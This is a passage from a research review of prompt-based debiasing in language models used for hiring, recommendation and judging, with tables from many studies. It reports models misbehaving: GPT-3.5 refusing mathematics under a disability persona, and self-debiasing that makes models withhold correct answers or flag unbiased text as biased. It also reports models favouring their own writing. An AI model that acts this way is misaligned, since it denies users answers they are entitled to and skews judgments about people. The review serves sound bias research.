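As recruiters, the models gave women clearly lower scores for assertive advertisements than for cooperative ones, while the difference for men was not statistically significant. The advertisement's text mattered more than its title. Women's scores still changed by 0.69 points when the title was hidden, but did not change significantly when only the title was visible.

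In the job-seeker role, the effect on women's scores disappeared. Kitahara and Yamaguchi suggest that judging someone else makes a model more likely to compare that person with a stereotype, while safety training may suppress stereotyped statements in the first person. They did not test this explanation.

Some of the stereotype remained, however. In the recruiter role, cooperative wording helped women 0.56 points more than it helped men. In the job-seeker role, the difference was still about 0.35 points, but much of it came from men's scores falling. The published tests cover each gender separately, so they don't show whether the difference between the two roles is larger than chance would produce.

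Changing the role also changed the question the models answered and moved the gender label from the candidate's profile to the model's own identity. The recruiter task also differs from ordinary screening, because the models judge whether a job suits a person, not whether the person is good enough for the job.

The results for race show that the job-seeker role does not remove bias in general. For this experiment, Kitahara and Yamaguchi wrote 20 pairs of advertisements with identical titles. In each pair, one advertisement used inclusive language about equal opportunity, while the other asked for things like "seamless cultural fit" and a polished style, which can be code for excluding people.

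| Group | Recruiter, inclusive | Recruiter, cultural fit | Job seeker, inclusive | Job seeker, cultural fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 7.16 | 6.16 | 8.11 | 7.42 |
| Black | 8.45 | 6.25 | 8.48 | 6.88 |
| Asian American | 8.26 | 6.69 | 8.43 | 7.35 |
| Hispanic | 8.38 | 6.41 | 8.52 | 7.27 |

The cultural-fit language lowered scores most for candidates who are not White, which Kitahara and Yamaguchi describe as a penalty on them. But in the recruiter role these candidates started much higher, and White candidates still had the lowest average afterward. White personas ended up ahead only in the job-seeker role. That may not be bias, since a Black applicant might have good reasons to avoid an employer who writes like this.

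The averages also hide opposite patterns in two of the models. In the recruiter role, Gemma 3 scored candidates who were not White up to 2.03 points higher than White candidates with inclusive advertisements, while Mistral scored them 1.27 points lower with cultural-fit advertisements. Which group a model favours therefore also depends on the model and the wording of the advertisement.

### The "unbiased linguistic analyst"

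None of the roles so far described the model as fair. In *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures*, Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues (2026) used an impartial role to try to reduce prejudice about dialect. They wrote 15 short statements in both Standard American English and African American English, such as "I'm just trying to get by" and "I'm just tryna get by". Three models then made eight kinds of judgment about the writer, including choosing adjectives and deciding whether the writer was a software engineer or a janitor.

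The baseline had no system prompt. The other version told the model it was "an unbiased linguistic analyst" and a safety-aware assistant, and that it must answer from the content alone, without relying on dialect or stereotypes. This prompt combines an impartial role with a fairness instruction, so the experiment can't show which had an effect.

Another language model then scored each answer for bias from 1 (least) to 10 (most). The table shows the average scores for the standard dialect and African American English, with the gap between them.

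| Model | No prompt: standard | No prompt: African American | Gap | With prompt: standard | With prompt: African American | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.21 | 6.24 | 2.03 | 2.67 | 3.34 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.2 | 2.33 | 3.52 | 1.19 | 2.08 | 3.55 | 1.47 |
| Phi-4 Mini | 1.83 | 2.08 | 0.25 | 1.63 | 1.92 | 0.29 |

The prompt cut Claude's gap by two thirds. Llama's gap grew, mainly because its score for the standard dialect improved while its average score for speakers of African American English barely changed.

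The standard deviations of individual scores ranged from 1.8 to 3.1 points and were often larger than the average. On a scale that starts at 1, that means most answers scored low and a few scored very high, so those few can change the gap. Each average covers 120 answers (15 statements × eight tasks). If those answers were independent, the fall in Claude's gap would be about 2.5 times its standard error, which is unlikely to be chance. The rise in Llama's gap would be only about 0.6 times its standard error, so it isn't good evidence that the prompt backfired.

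Using a model as the judge adds more uncertainty. Ullasci and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may have the same stereotypes as the models it scores, and so miss some of them. The scores are therefore better for comparing prompts than for measuring how biased an answer is.

Some tasks have results that anyone can count without a judge. Claude called 1 of the 15 speakers of African American English a software engineer without the prompt and 6 with it. It called 7 speakers of the standard dialect software engineers without the prompt. Llama trusted 7 of the 15 speakers of African American English with an important task without the prompt and 4 with it. It trusted 11 speakers of the standard dialect both times. These counts support the judge's verdict on both models, though Llama's drop of three answers is very small.

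Ullasci and colleagues got their most consistent results when one copy of the model wrote an answer, another criticised it for unsupported assumptions, and a third revised it. This procedure produced the smallest gap in all three models (0.38 for Claude, 0.51 for Llama and −0.04 for Phi).

### Experts and generous people

A role can also describe expertise or character without mentioning bias. In *When LLMs Imagine People*, Cao, Thomas and Acuna Agost (2026) asked models to invent user profiles and measured how strongly traits such as gender and ethnicity were associated with occupation, education, class and interests. Telling the models to act as an expert in user research did not significantly reduce any of the 16 associations tested. The researchers appear to have tested only for reductions, and all 16 p-values were above 0.59, so the role may have strengthened the associations slightly.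 An instruction to avoid stereotypes made no significant difference either.

*Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tested character more directly. The model played one of four people sharing ten items and judged whether its own share was acceptable. In some runs, one extra sentence described it as generous and caring, or as selfish. Neither sentence consistently raised or lowered the proportion of shares the models accepted. The generous persona made some models more willing to accept certain divisions and less willing to accept others.

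The question had a clearer effect than the persona. Phi-4 was content with its share in 63% of cases when asked whether the share was acceptable, but in 26% when asked whether it wanted to swap with someone else. People's answers changed in a similar way. This is a reason for caution about Kitahara and Yamaguchi's comparison, which changed the question along with the role.

### Earlier experiments with personas

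Earlier research had found that a persona can have unintended effects. *Bias Runs Deep* (Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) gave four models 19 demographic identities and tested them on 24 sets of questions in subjects such as mathematics, law and medicine. When GPT-3.5 answered as a physically disabled person, its scores were 33% lower on average than when it answered as an able-bodied person. It sometimes refused to do mathematics because of the disability, although it rejected that stereotype when asked about it directly. Instructions not to make stereotyped assumptions had little or no effect. An employer who gives an artificial recruiter an age, sex or religion to make it more lifelike could therefore change its judgment as well as its tone.

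*Prompting Techniques for Reducing Social Bias in LLMs* (Kamruzzaman and Kim, 2024) comes closest to comparing an impartial role with a rule that has the same content. Five models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, filled in blanks in sentences where one of the options was a stereotype. One prompt stated the rule that the response should be unbiased and not rely on stereotypes. Another assigned the model the role of a person who always makes sure of this.

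On average, the rule against bias slightly reduced stereotyped answers, and adding a human persona reduced them further. A persona also helped without the rule. Telling the model to act as a person who answers slowly and thoughtfully reduced stereotyped answers by over 3% compared with the plain prompt.

This modestly supports writing a fairness rule as a description of who the model is. But the persona prompts also included an instruction to stay in strict accordance with that identity, and the extra emphasis may explain part of the benefit. The models are old, and filling in a blank is much simpler than judging an applicant. None of these experiments compared "you are a fair recruiter" with an equivalent rule on real résumés.

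## Do the instructions reduce bias or move it?

A fairness instruction can reduce bias, move it, or do both. In *Can Fairness Be Prompted?*, Rotar, Rampisela and Maistro (2026) gave Gemma 2 a fairness instruction and asked it to recommend jobs. Its recommendations became more even across age groups but less even across genders. An employer who checked only age would have seen only the improvement.

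### What counts as a reduction

An impartiality prompt reduces bias if it narrows an outcome gap without opening another gap or making the decisions worse. A better score on one test can't show all of this, so *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) measures both fairness and validity, which is roughly how well the screening picks out qualified candidates.

Four other changes can look like a reduction. The examples in the table are invented.

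| What changes | Example | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| The favoured group | Men lead by 6 points without the prompt, and women lead by 5 with it | Report which group is ahead |
| Every group's result, by the same amount | Average scores rise from 6 and 7 to 7 and 8 | Compare the gaps, not the scores |
| The measure that shows the bias | Interview decisions even out, but the model still suggests lower pay for women | Test several outcomes |
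| The accuracy of the answers | The model no longer says which applicant lacks a licence, though the résumés make it clear | Include questions with a known answer |

Averages can hide these changes, because opposite gaps in two occupations can cancel out, as can opposite racial preferences in two models such as Gemma 3 and Mistral.

### Giving a model a kinder personality

In *The Illusion of Debiasing*, Feng, Fang and Evans (2026) tested whether a prompt that changes a language model's personality also changes its bias, using GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-V3.2. Each prompt told the language model to act as someone high or low in one of the six traits in HEXACO, a psychological model of personality, which made twelve personas. The traits are honesty-humility, emotionality, extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness to experience. The persona high in honesty-humility,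 for example, avoids manipulating others and feels little temptation to break rules.

The models' answers to a 100-item personality questionnaire generally moved in the intended direction. Feng and colleagues then ran three tests of bias, in which the models chose an answer, wrote freely and matched words. The researchers describe each test as going deeper than the last.

The multiple-choice test used the same collection of questions as the one about the grandfather and the cab, and only those where the text doesn't give the answer. The bias score is

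100 × (share of answers that are wrong) × (2 × share of wrong answers that fit the stereotype − 1)

The score equals the number of stereotyped answers minus the number that go against the stereotype, divided by the number of questions. Without a persona, GPT-4o-mini scored 0 on gender and race but 70 on physical appearance and 46.7 on social class. None of the personas consistently lowered the scores. The dishonest persona (low honesty-humility) raised Llama's scores on physical appearance and social class to 100, the maximum. Almost all the scores the paper discusses are multiples of about 3.3, which suggests around 30 questions per category, so small differences between personas mean little.

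In the writing test, models continued sentences about people and groups, and a program scored how positive each text was, from −1 to 1. Feng and colleagues measured the average difference between groups. If there are *K* groups and μ is a group's average score, the between-group gap is

*G* = (2 / (*K*(*K* − 1))) × the sum of |μ<sub>i</sub> − μ<sub>j</sub>| over all pairs of groups

and the effect of a persona is

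change in gap = *G* with the persona − *G* without it

A positive change means the persona widened the gap. With only two groups, *G* is the difference between their averages. Suppose texts about one group average 0.20 and texts about the other average 0.30. With a friendly persona, the averages become 0.40 and 0.50. The tone has improved for both groups, but the gap is still 0.10, so the change is zero.

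Because *G* doesn't record direction, it also wouldn't show a reversal. If the scores became 0.50 and 0.40 instead, the gap would still be 0.10 even though the other group was now ahead.

Personas clearly changed the tone of the texts. For many traits, both the high and the low version made the writing more positive. The gaps between groups mostly did not change reliably. Of the 144 combinations of model, persona and subject, a small minority had a 95% interval for the change in the gap that excluded zero, and about seven would do so by chance.

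The GPT-4o-mini results are the best evidence that personas moved bias. The averages in this table are calculated from the published results.

| Subject | Gap without a persona | Average gap with a persona | Personas with a smaller gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.170 | 0.103 | 9 of 12 |
| Race | 0.152 | 0.082 | 11 of 12 |
| Political ideology | 0.178 | 0.159 | 9 of 12 |
| Religion | 0.076 | 0.137 | 0 of 12 |

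The racial gap shrank with most personas, while the religious gap grew with all of them. The personas may not have traded one bias for the other, because all twelve comparisons for each gap use the same no-persona baseline. If that baseline happened to be unusually large for race and unusually small for religion, most personas would show this pattern even if they had no effect.

The scoring is another reason for doubt. When another language model rated a sample of the texts, its ratings matched the program's on the direction of 76% of the changes in tone but only 54% of the changes in the gap, which is little better than chance. The evidence that personas change tone is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they redistribute bias between groups.

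In the word test, a model had to match each word in a list with one of two labels, such as "black" or "white". A score of 1 means every match fits the stereotype. Without a persona, the three models averaged 0.98, 1.00 and 0.93. Most personas changed nothing, and the largest change was a fall of 0.43. Each score came from a single run, so an isolated fall could be due to chance.

None of the personas was a fair recruiter, the prompts didn't mention bias or demographic groups, and the models judged no résumés. The results therefore can't show that a fairness instruction would leave gaps in place, and Feng and colleagues limit their conclusion to short personality prompts. But the distinction between a model's overall tone and the gaps between groups still applies to hiring. If an impartial role makes a model write more kindly about every applicant, the employer still doesn't know whether the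 model favors one group.

### Models that pass direct tests of bias

The word test comes from *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025). On existing tests, GPT-4 correctly chose "not enough info" for 98% of the stereotype questions that the text didn't answer, and it disagreed with openly sexist statements. Bai and colleagues wanted to know whether stereotypes would appear when the question was less direct.

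They adapted the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people pair concepts. Their version for language models uses the pairings themselves. In one example, GPT-4 had to write "boy" or "girl" next to 14 school subjects. It gave "girl" to five humanities subjects and two sciences, and "boy" to five sciences and two humanities subjects. The score adds the share of "girl" words that fit the stereotype to the share of "boy" words that do, then subtracts 1:

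5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43

A score of zero means no overall leaning. Bai and colleagues tested 21 stereotypes across eight models and found stereotyped associations for 19 of them. In one example about race, GPT-4 matched all eight positive words with "white" and all eight negative words with "black".

GPT-4 was also tested on decisions. It wrote short profiles of a Black and a White candidate, then recommended one for an executive job and the other for a secretarial job. It was more likely to recommend the Black candidate for the secretarial job. Overall, the decisions were less biased than the word associations.

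*Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024 preprint) compares these choices with yes-or-no decisions about one person at a time. GPT-4 was less biased in the yes-or-no decisions. When asked whether female students should study science, it said yes 91% of the time. As in Rozado's experiments on CVs, comparing two people revealed a preference that was largely hidden when they were judged separately.

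Higher word scores also went with more biased decisions. Each one-point increase in the score was associated with about 2.7 times the odds of a decision against the disadvantaged group. However, GPT-4 did both tasks in the same prompt, so its word choices could have influenced the decision that followed.

A high word score doesn't show that a model will reject Black applicants. The task makes the model choose between two labels, and a model could use information about stereotypes to solve what looks like a puzzle. Bai and colleagues don't necessarily want a score of zero, since it might mean the model can't recognize stereotypes. In Gaebler and colleagues' test, models from some of the same companies generally rated Black applicants above White ones, so a model can apparently associate "black" with negative words and still favour a Black candidate on a résumé.

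Other research has found the same contrast between direct and indirect questions. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) tested seven models in English and Spanish. The models showed no bias when asked directly, but mostly matched negative words with "transgender" and positive ones with "cisgender".

These associations can change without retraining. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, repeated the word test with and without letting the models reason before answering. Claude Opus 4.1's average score fell from 0.59 to 0.18 with reasoning. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 0.13, compared with 0.41 for GPT-4.1, although these are different models. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B hardly changed.

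Apsel and Jones gave no fairness instruction, so the experiment doesn't show that one would have the same effect. But it weakens the idea that word associations form a fixed core beneath a model's answers. All of these tests measure the text a model produces and don't directly examine what happens inside it.

### Fairer by age, less fair by gender

The recommender experiment is closer to hiring, and it is one of the few to compare an impartial role with fairness instructions. Rotar and colleagues tested three small open models on 300 users sampled from a job website and 300 from a news service. Each prompt listed ten items from a user's history and asked for five recommendations. The neutral version called the person "this user". Other versions used "him", "her" or "them", or a description that suggested an age, such as "a college student" or "a senior citizen".

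The researchers added one of three texts to the prompt. In the impartial role, they told the model it was an "unbiased" recommender that does not discriminate by gender, age or other sensitive attributes. In the general instruction, they asked it to reflect on possible biases and be fair to every group. In the specific instruction, they again asked it to reflect but named the attribute to watch, such as gender.

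To measure fairness, they compared the recommendations for each group with those for "this user". One measure was the overlap between the two lists, calculated as the number of shared items divided by the number of distinct items across both lists. The table shows the difference in average overlap for job recommendations between the groups with the highest and lowest averages, so lower numbers are better.

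| Model | Attribute | No fairness text | Impartial role | General instruction | Specific instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | Gender | 0.061 | 0.167 | 0.173 | 0.180 |
| Llama 3.1 | Gender | 0.077 | 0.158 | 0.121 | 0.027 |
| Mistral | Gender | 0.106 | 0.158 | 0.129 | 0.080 |
| Gemma 2 | Age | 0.571 | 0.366 | 0.467 | 0.360 |
| Llama 3.1 | Age | 0.504 | 0.337 | 0.139 | 0.191 |
| Mistral | Age | 0.354 | 0.370 | 0.286 | 0.293 |

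Rotar and colleagues report that asking models to be fair improved fairness by up to 74%. That figure comes from Llama's job recommendations, compared by age, with the general instruction. There, a related measure, the standard deviation of the overlaps across groups, fell from 0.208 to 0.054.

The results for gender were much worse. All three texts nearly tripled Gemma's gender gap, and the impartial role widened the gap in all three models. The specific instruction narrowed it in Llama and Mistral, so naming the attribute may have worked better than calling the model unbiased. But only the instructions asked the model to reflect, which could also explain the difference.

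The measure can also improve because one group's recommendations move away from the neutral list. Suppose students' recommendations have an overlap of 0.2 with that list and older people's have 0.6, a difference of 0.4. If a prompt lowers the older group's overlap to 0.2, the difference falls to zero, although both groups now get very different jobs from those recommended to "this user". Something similar happened with news recommendations by age, where the scores looked excellent because almost nothing overlapped for any group. Some of the 74% could have the same cause.

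The specific instruction also made the models recommend some topics too often. When the prompt referred to the user as "her" and asked for no gender bias, the models recommended more news about women's achievements and women's sports. Recommendations for "him" and "them" stayed largely the same. The instruction to disregard gender apparently led the models to give it more weight. The general instruction, which didn't mention gender, produced the most neutral wording.

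### Stereotypes that survive debiasing prompts

*Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model's existing stereotypes carry over when it is prompted to do a task. The researchers, most of whom work at Apple, used sentences with two occupations and one pronoun, such as "The carpenter phoned the nurse because she was running late" (an invented example). The model had to say who the pronoun referred to. Only some of the sentences had a clear answer.

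For each of 40 occupations, they measured how much more often the model chose it when the pronoun was "he" than when it was "she", then averaged these differences, ignoring direction. They also calculated the correlation between these differences and those in the model's ordinary text predictions. A correlation near 1 means the same jobs still lean towards men or women. The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B, along with its accuracy on sentences that had a clear answer.

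| Method | Average bias (points) | Correlation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 27.8 | 0.98 | 94.9% |
| Short debiasing text | 25.8 | 0.96 | 94.2% |
| Debiasing instruction, then self-review | 28.5 | 0.96 | 92.0% |
| Debiasing role, then self-review | 28.6 | 0.96 | 93.8% |
| Explanation of stereotypes first | 29.0 | 0.97 | 94.0% |
| Neutral placeholders first, then the original words | 5.7 | 0.69 | 90.3% |
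| Reversed stereotypes about "all" workers | 18.1 | −0.62 | 87.9% |
| Reversed stereotypes about "most" workers | 9.3 | −0.47 | 96.0% |

The role, the instruction and the explanation barely changed the pattern of bias across occupations, and they left the average bias about the same or slightly higher. The correlation measures only the pattern, so it would still be 1 if a prompt cut every occupation's bias by 90%.

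The reversed stereotypes in the prompt included statements that all flutists are men and all drummers are women. Average bias fell by about a third, but the correlation turned negative, with many occupations now leaning the other way. Accuracy on sentences that matched the usual stereotype fell from 98% to 80%. Changing "all" to "most" avoided most of that drop and reduced the bias further.

Neutral placeholders worked best on this model, with some loss of accuracy. They worked less well on other models, where the correlation stayed at 0.88 for Llama 3 70B, 0.93 for Falcon 40B and 0.95 for Mistral 7B. Sivakumar and colleagues conclude that no prompt they tried worked consistently across models, tasks and groups. Still, the method worked on one model, which is a good reason not to dismiss prompts altogether.

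### When correct answers become wrong

A model can avoid stereotypes by refusing to draw conclusions, but this is right only when the text lacks the evidence for one. Liu, Xie and Zhang (2024), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Social Bias for Large Language Models in Open-ended Settings*, tested models with and without that evidence. One version of the cab question adds that the grandson was struggling with the app, so the correct answer is the grandson, not "Can't be determined".

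They tested "self-debiasing", in which the prompt asks the model to remove bias from its own answers. The table shows GPT-4o's results on multiple-choice questions, which are labelled "clear" or "unclear" depending on whether they include the information needed to answer them.

| Subject | Bias on unclear questions, before | Bias on unclear questions, after | Accuracy on clear questions, before | Accuracy on clear questions, after |
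|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.308 | 0 | 98.2% | 57.2% |
| Gender | 0.015 | 0 | 93.5% | 42.6% |
| Race | 0.003 | 0 | 94.1% | 64.6% |
| Religion | 0.085 | 0.035 | 78.3% | 30.7% |

A test with only unclear questions would make self-debiasing look almost perfect. On gender, GPT-4o had very little bias to remove, yet it lost more than half of its correct answers when it used self-debiasing. Feng and colleagues' multiple-choice test couldn't have detected this loss because it left out the clear questions.

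Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) found in *Rethinking Prompt-based Debiasing in Large Language Models* that Llama2-7B-Chat was good at identifying biased content but also labelled over 90% of unbiased content as biased. They warn that evasive answers and poor measures can make debiasing prompts appear to work.

Liu and colleagues got better results by giving the model worked examples that taught it to check first whether the text contained the answer. GPT-4o's accuracy on clear age questions rose to 99.4%, while its bias on unclear ones stayed near zero. But when GPT-3.5 answered in its own words, the same method cut its accuracy on clear age questions from 90.6% to 60.6%.

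None of these questions involved ranking candidates, but the same error could matter in hiring. If only one of two applicants for a driving job has a licence, a cautious model might call them equally suitable because the unlicensed applicant is older. An employer could test for this error by including some pairs of résumés in which one candidate is plainly better qualified.

### Is favouring a disadvantaged group bias or correction?

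Many newer models favour women or Black candidates when résumés are identical. Whether a prompt should remove that preference depends partly on what the employer means by "fair", because treating equally qualified people alike can conflict with selecting groups at equal rates.

In the earlier example of a job that requires a licence, accepting equal numbers of men and women meant taking ten unlicensed women over ten licensed men. Suppose fewer women held licences because employers used to refuse to train them. One employer would still call the choice discrimination, and another would say it makes up for past discrimination.

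Gao and colleagues take the first view. They write that neither the older preference for White candidates nor the newer one for Black candidates is desirable, because both violate equal treatment. A White applicant rejected under the newer preference may never have benefited from past discrimination. A name is also a poor guide to what someone has overcome, since a Black applicant from a wealthy family would get the same advantage as one from a poor family.

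One argument for correction is that a résumé reflects opportunities as well as ability. If one group has had fewer opportunities, treating identical résumés alike carries that disadvantage forward. Bertrand and Mullainathan also found that human employers discriminated between equally strong résumés, so a neutral model at one company would not make up for what applicants lose elsewhere. Sivakumar and colleagues refer to a view of fairness called "We're All Equal", in which a skew between groups is a sign of structural bias that needs correcting.

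Part of this disagreement is about facts. If people from a disadvantaged group do better at work than others with the same résumé, giving them some preference would make selection more accurate, but if they do equally well, the case for preferring them has to rest on justice. A paired test can't show whether they do better, because it doesn't measure job performance.

Even someone who supports correcting for disadvantage has reason to distrust a preference that a model acquired by accident. Karvonen and Marks found gaps in favour of Black candidates that varied widely between models, and no one had chosen their size or matched it to a measured disadvantage. A deliberate policy would at least have a stated purpose and size that applicants and courts could examine.

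### How the wording takes a side

An impartiality prompt can settle this dispute without the operator noticing. The texts that researchers have tested differ in what they ask for.

| Wording | What it implies |
|---|---|
| Do not be biased "toward or against any group" | Equal treatment, with no preference in either direction |
| The user does not support affirmative action | No corrective preference, but nothing about prejudice against disadvantaged groups |
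| It is illegal to discriminate against applicants by gender or race | No discrimination, but no explicit position on corrective preference |
| Check whether a requirement mainly excludes protected groups | Some help for disadvantaged groups, by questioning the standard itself |
| Uphold diversity, equity and inclusion, and be "fair and unbiased" | Possibly both equal representation and equal treatment |

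The long statement of principles that Karvonen and Marks tested includes an unusually explicit sentence, "Equity in hiring isn't achieved by shifting the bias". A supporter of correction would reject that sentence, since such a policy aims to shift the outcome. Even with this wording, the models favoured Black candidates in the Meta setting.

An employer who wants equal treatment should therefore prohibit preferences in both directions and then check which group is ahead. If the prompt only asks the model to be "fair", its training may determine which meaning of the word it applies. The law-school experiment suggests this, because the gaps ran in opposite directions at different stages of training.

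## Can instructions stop a model favouring list position, its own writing or early successes?

A model that ignores gender and race could still choose a candidate because they came last in the list, prefer résumés that a language model wrote, or keep hiring from a group whose first members did well. Researchers have tried to prevent all three with instructions. Warnings about list order made no reliable difference. An instruction to ignore who wrote a résumé helped some models much more than others, and general appeals to fairness did little to reduce stereotypes that formed during the task. Changing the procedure or the goal usually worked better.

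### A prompt that told the judge to ignore order

The early evidence on order comes from models that judged chatbots' answers, not job candidates. In *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) tested a widely used prompt for scoring two answers from 1 to 10 and then explaining the scores. It included an instruction to make sure that the order of the answers "does not affect your judgment". The researchers took answers to 80 questions from two chatbots, Vicuna-13B and ChatGPT, and submitted each pair in both orders.

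| Judge | Vicuna's wins when listed first | Vicuna's wins when listed second | Questions where the verdict changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 51.3% | 23.8% | 37 of 80 |
| ChatGPT | 2.5% | 82.5% | 66 of 80 |

GPT-4 favoured the first answer and ChatGPT favoured the second. Order mattered less when the answers differed more in quality. When Vicuna competed against a weaker chatbot, swapping the answers' order changed GPT-4's verdict on only 4 of the 80 questions. In hiring, the order effect should therefore most harm candidates who are closely matched.

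The instruction was not enough, but Wang and colleagues did not run the same prompt without it, so their experiment can't show whether it helped. The model also gave its scores first, and the instruction about order applied to the explanation that followed. When the researchers asked for the explanation before the scores, GPT-4's agreement with human judges rose from 52.7% to 56.5%, and ChatGPT's from 44.4% to 52.6%.

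### A warning, with and without

A newer experiment, reported in *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026), includes the missing comparison. Three models compared pairs of chatbot answers in both orders, with and without a warning about order. The researchers also tested self-critique, in which the model reviews its first verdict for signs of bias and then decides again. The table shows how often each model gave the same verdict in both orders.

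| Model | Standard prompt | With a warning | With self-critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.4% | 85.6% | 91.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 80.0% | 83.9% | 78.2% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 83.7% | 86.4% | 87.8% |

The warning made Claude slightly less consistent and Gemma and gpt-oss-120b slightly more consistent. All three changes could be due to chance, because with 500 pairs per model, each is less than 1.7 times its standard error if the two conditions are treated as independent. Self-critique helped Claude and Gemma but did worse than the standard prompt on gpt-oss-120b, the only such case among the 21 combinations of seven biases and three models.

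The same kind of warning worked much better against fabricated citations. When wrong answers cited invented studies, a warning raised Claude's accuracy from 78.8% to 90.6% and Gemma's from 51.0% to 74.8%. One possible reason is that a citation appears in the text, so the model can discount it. An order effect does not appear in the text, because the model is given the candidates in only one order and can't compare its answer with the one it would give if they were swapped. Yin and colleagues did not test this explanation.

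### Order effects between unequal candidates

Order matters in résumé screening even when one candidate is better qualified. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested four open-weight models on 14 job descriptions from India. For each job they generated a baseline résumé, then made weaker versions by removing required qualifications and stronger ones by adding preferred qualifications. Experts in the relevant fields agreed with the intended ranking in about 80% of their judgments.

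All four models picked the stronger résumé more often when it was listed second. The increase was 58% for Nemotron-3-Ultra and 45% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. When the stronger résumé was listed first, these two models chose it less than half the time. Roy and colleagues conclude that the weaker candidate was then more likely to win, but some of the remaining verdicts may have been ties, which the models could also declare. In lists of four, the strongest candidate's chances were best when it was listed last and fell the closer it was to the top.

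Rozado's models had mostly favoured whoever came first, so an employer can't assume which position has the advantage. A prompt that warns only against favouring the first candidate could miss the problem or make it worse. Roy and colleagues did not test a warning about order, so their results show how large the effect can be, but not whether an instruction would reduce it.

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) found almost no order effect. Five models compared 50 pairs of identical answers, and the preference for the first position was never more than 0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1, a net difference of two pairs. But the models could answer "tie", the obvious answer for identical texts, so the test doesn't show what a model does when one candidate is slightly better.

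### Why judging both orders works differently

An employer can instruct a model to ignore the order in which two candidates are listed, but can't tell from a single judgment whether the instruction worked. Having the model judge the candidates in both orders doesn't require it to change. Order still influences each judgment, but it helps each candidate once, so the effect cancels out when the results are combined.

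Suppose a model thinks candidate A deserves 7 points and candidate B 6.5, but adds a point to whoever comes second.

| Order | A's score | B's score | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 7 | 7.5 | B |
| B, then A | 8 | 6.5 | A |
| Average | 7.5 | 7 | A |

Both averages are half a point too high, but the difference between them is correct. The order effect cancels out exactly only if being listed second raises every candidate's score by the same amount. If it raised B's score more than A's, some of the effect would remain.

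When the model gives only a verdict, there are no scores to average. Soumik keeps the verdict if it is the same in both orders and records a tie if it isn't. In the example, this rule would produce a tie and lose the information that A was slightly better. The employer would also learn that the choice depended on order, which is a good reason for a person to look at the two applications.

Longer lists need more than one swap. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) describes the general principle that each option must appear equally often in each position. For four candidates, four requests are enough if every candidate moves down one place each time and the last moves to the top. Shuffling the list once per vacancy takes fewer requests and stops any group from being listed first more often in the long run, but a candidate who lands in a bad position is still at a disadvantage.

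Combining orders at least doubles the number of requests and removes only the order effect. If the model prefers women in both orders, the average will still favour them. The gain in accuracy may also be small. When Wang and colleagues collected six scores for each answer, GPT-4 agreed with human judges on 60.9% of 80 questions using one order and 62.5% using three scores from each order, a difference of about one question.

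Scoring candidates one at a time avoids the problem of candidate order. In Roy and colleagues' audit, scores out of 100 were also good at detecting weaker applications. After the researchers removed three required qualifications, every model's average score fell for at least 13 of the 14 jobs. Yes-or-no decisions were much less sensitive, and Nemotron's shortlisting rate fell for only 2 jobs. However, a prompt that lists the possible scores with descriptions can introduce another order effect, because a model may favour whichever score appears in a certain place. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* proposes balancing the order of the listed scores to correct this bias.

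### Models that prefer their own writing

Many applicants now use a language model to write their résumés, and an employer may use the same model to judge them. Xu, Li and Jiang's *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) tested whether this gives those applicants an advantage. They started with 2,245 résumés that people had written before such tools were common. Nine models each read every résumé without its opening summary and wrote a new summary. Each model then compared its summary with the person's, shown in random order, and picked the stronger without seeing a job description or the rest of the résumé.

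Eight of the nine models favoured their own summaries over the human ones, by 26 to 98 percentage points. The gap is the share of choices that went to the model's own summary minus the share that went to the human one, so a gap of 98 points means that the model chose its own summary 99% of the time.

The models' summaries might simply have been better. To allow for this, Xu and colleagues used a statistical model that accounts for differences in length, tone, grammar and how well each summary matches the rest of the résumé. If *β* is the effect that remains for the model's own writing, measured in log odds, the adjusted gap is

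*e*<sup>*β*</sup> / (1 + *e*<sup>*β*</sup>) − 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>*β*</sup>)

GPT-4o's adjusted gap was 82 points, so it would choose its own summary over a human one with the same measured features about 91% of the time. The larger models had gaps of 67 to 82 points, compared with 28 for Mistral 7B and about 12 for Llama 3.2 3B.

These features are only a rough guide to quality, so the researchers also asked people to compare some of the summaries without telling them who had written each one. The three models in this check, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B, tended to choose their own version even when people preferred the human one. The check was small, with three people judging 30 pairs for each model.

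Much of the large gap attributed to "self-preference" could be a preference for machine-written prose in general. When GPT-4o compared its own summaries with DeepSeek-V3's, it preferred DeepSeek's. After the adjustment for quality, only DeepSeek consistently favoured its own summaries over those of the other two models, by 12 and 15.5 points. Either kind of preference puts applicants who write without AI help at a disadvantage.

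Xu and colleagues also simulated shortlisting. They had a model choose four résumés from a pool containing five human-written and five machine-written versions for the same candidates. Depending on the occupation, the machine-written versions were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted. The advantage was largest in fields such as sales and accounting.

### An instruction and a vote

Xu and colleagues then tried two remedies. First, they instructed the model in the system prompt to focus only on the quality of the content, and not to consider or infer whether a person or an AI had written the résumé. Second, they took a majority vote among the original model and two small ones, Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, which had shown little or no self-preference. The table gives the adjusted gaps in percentage points.

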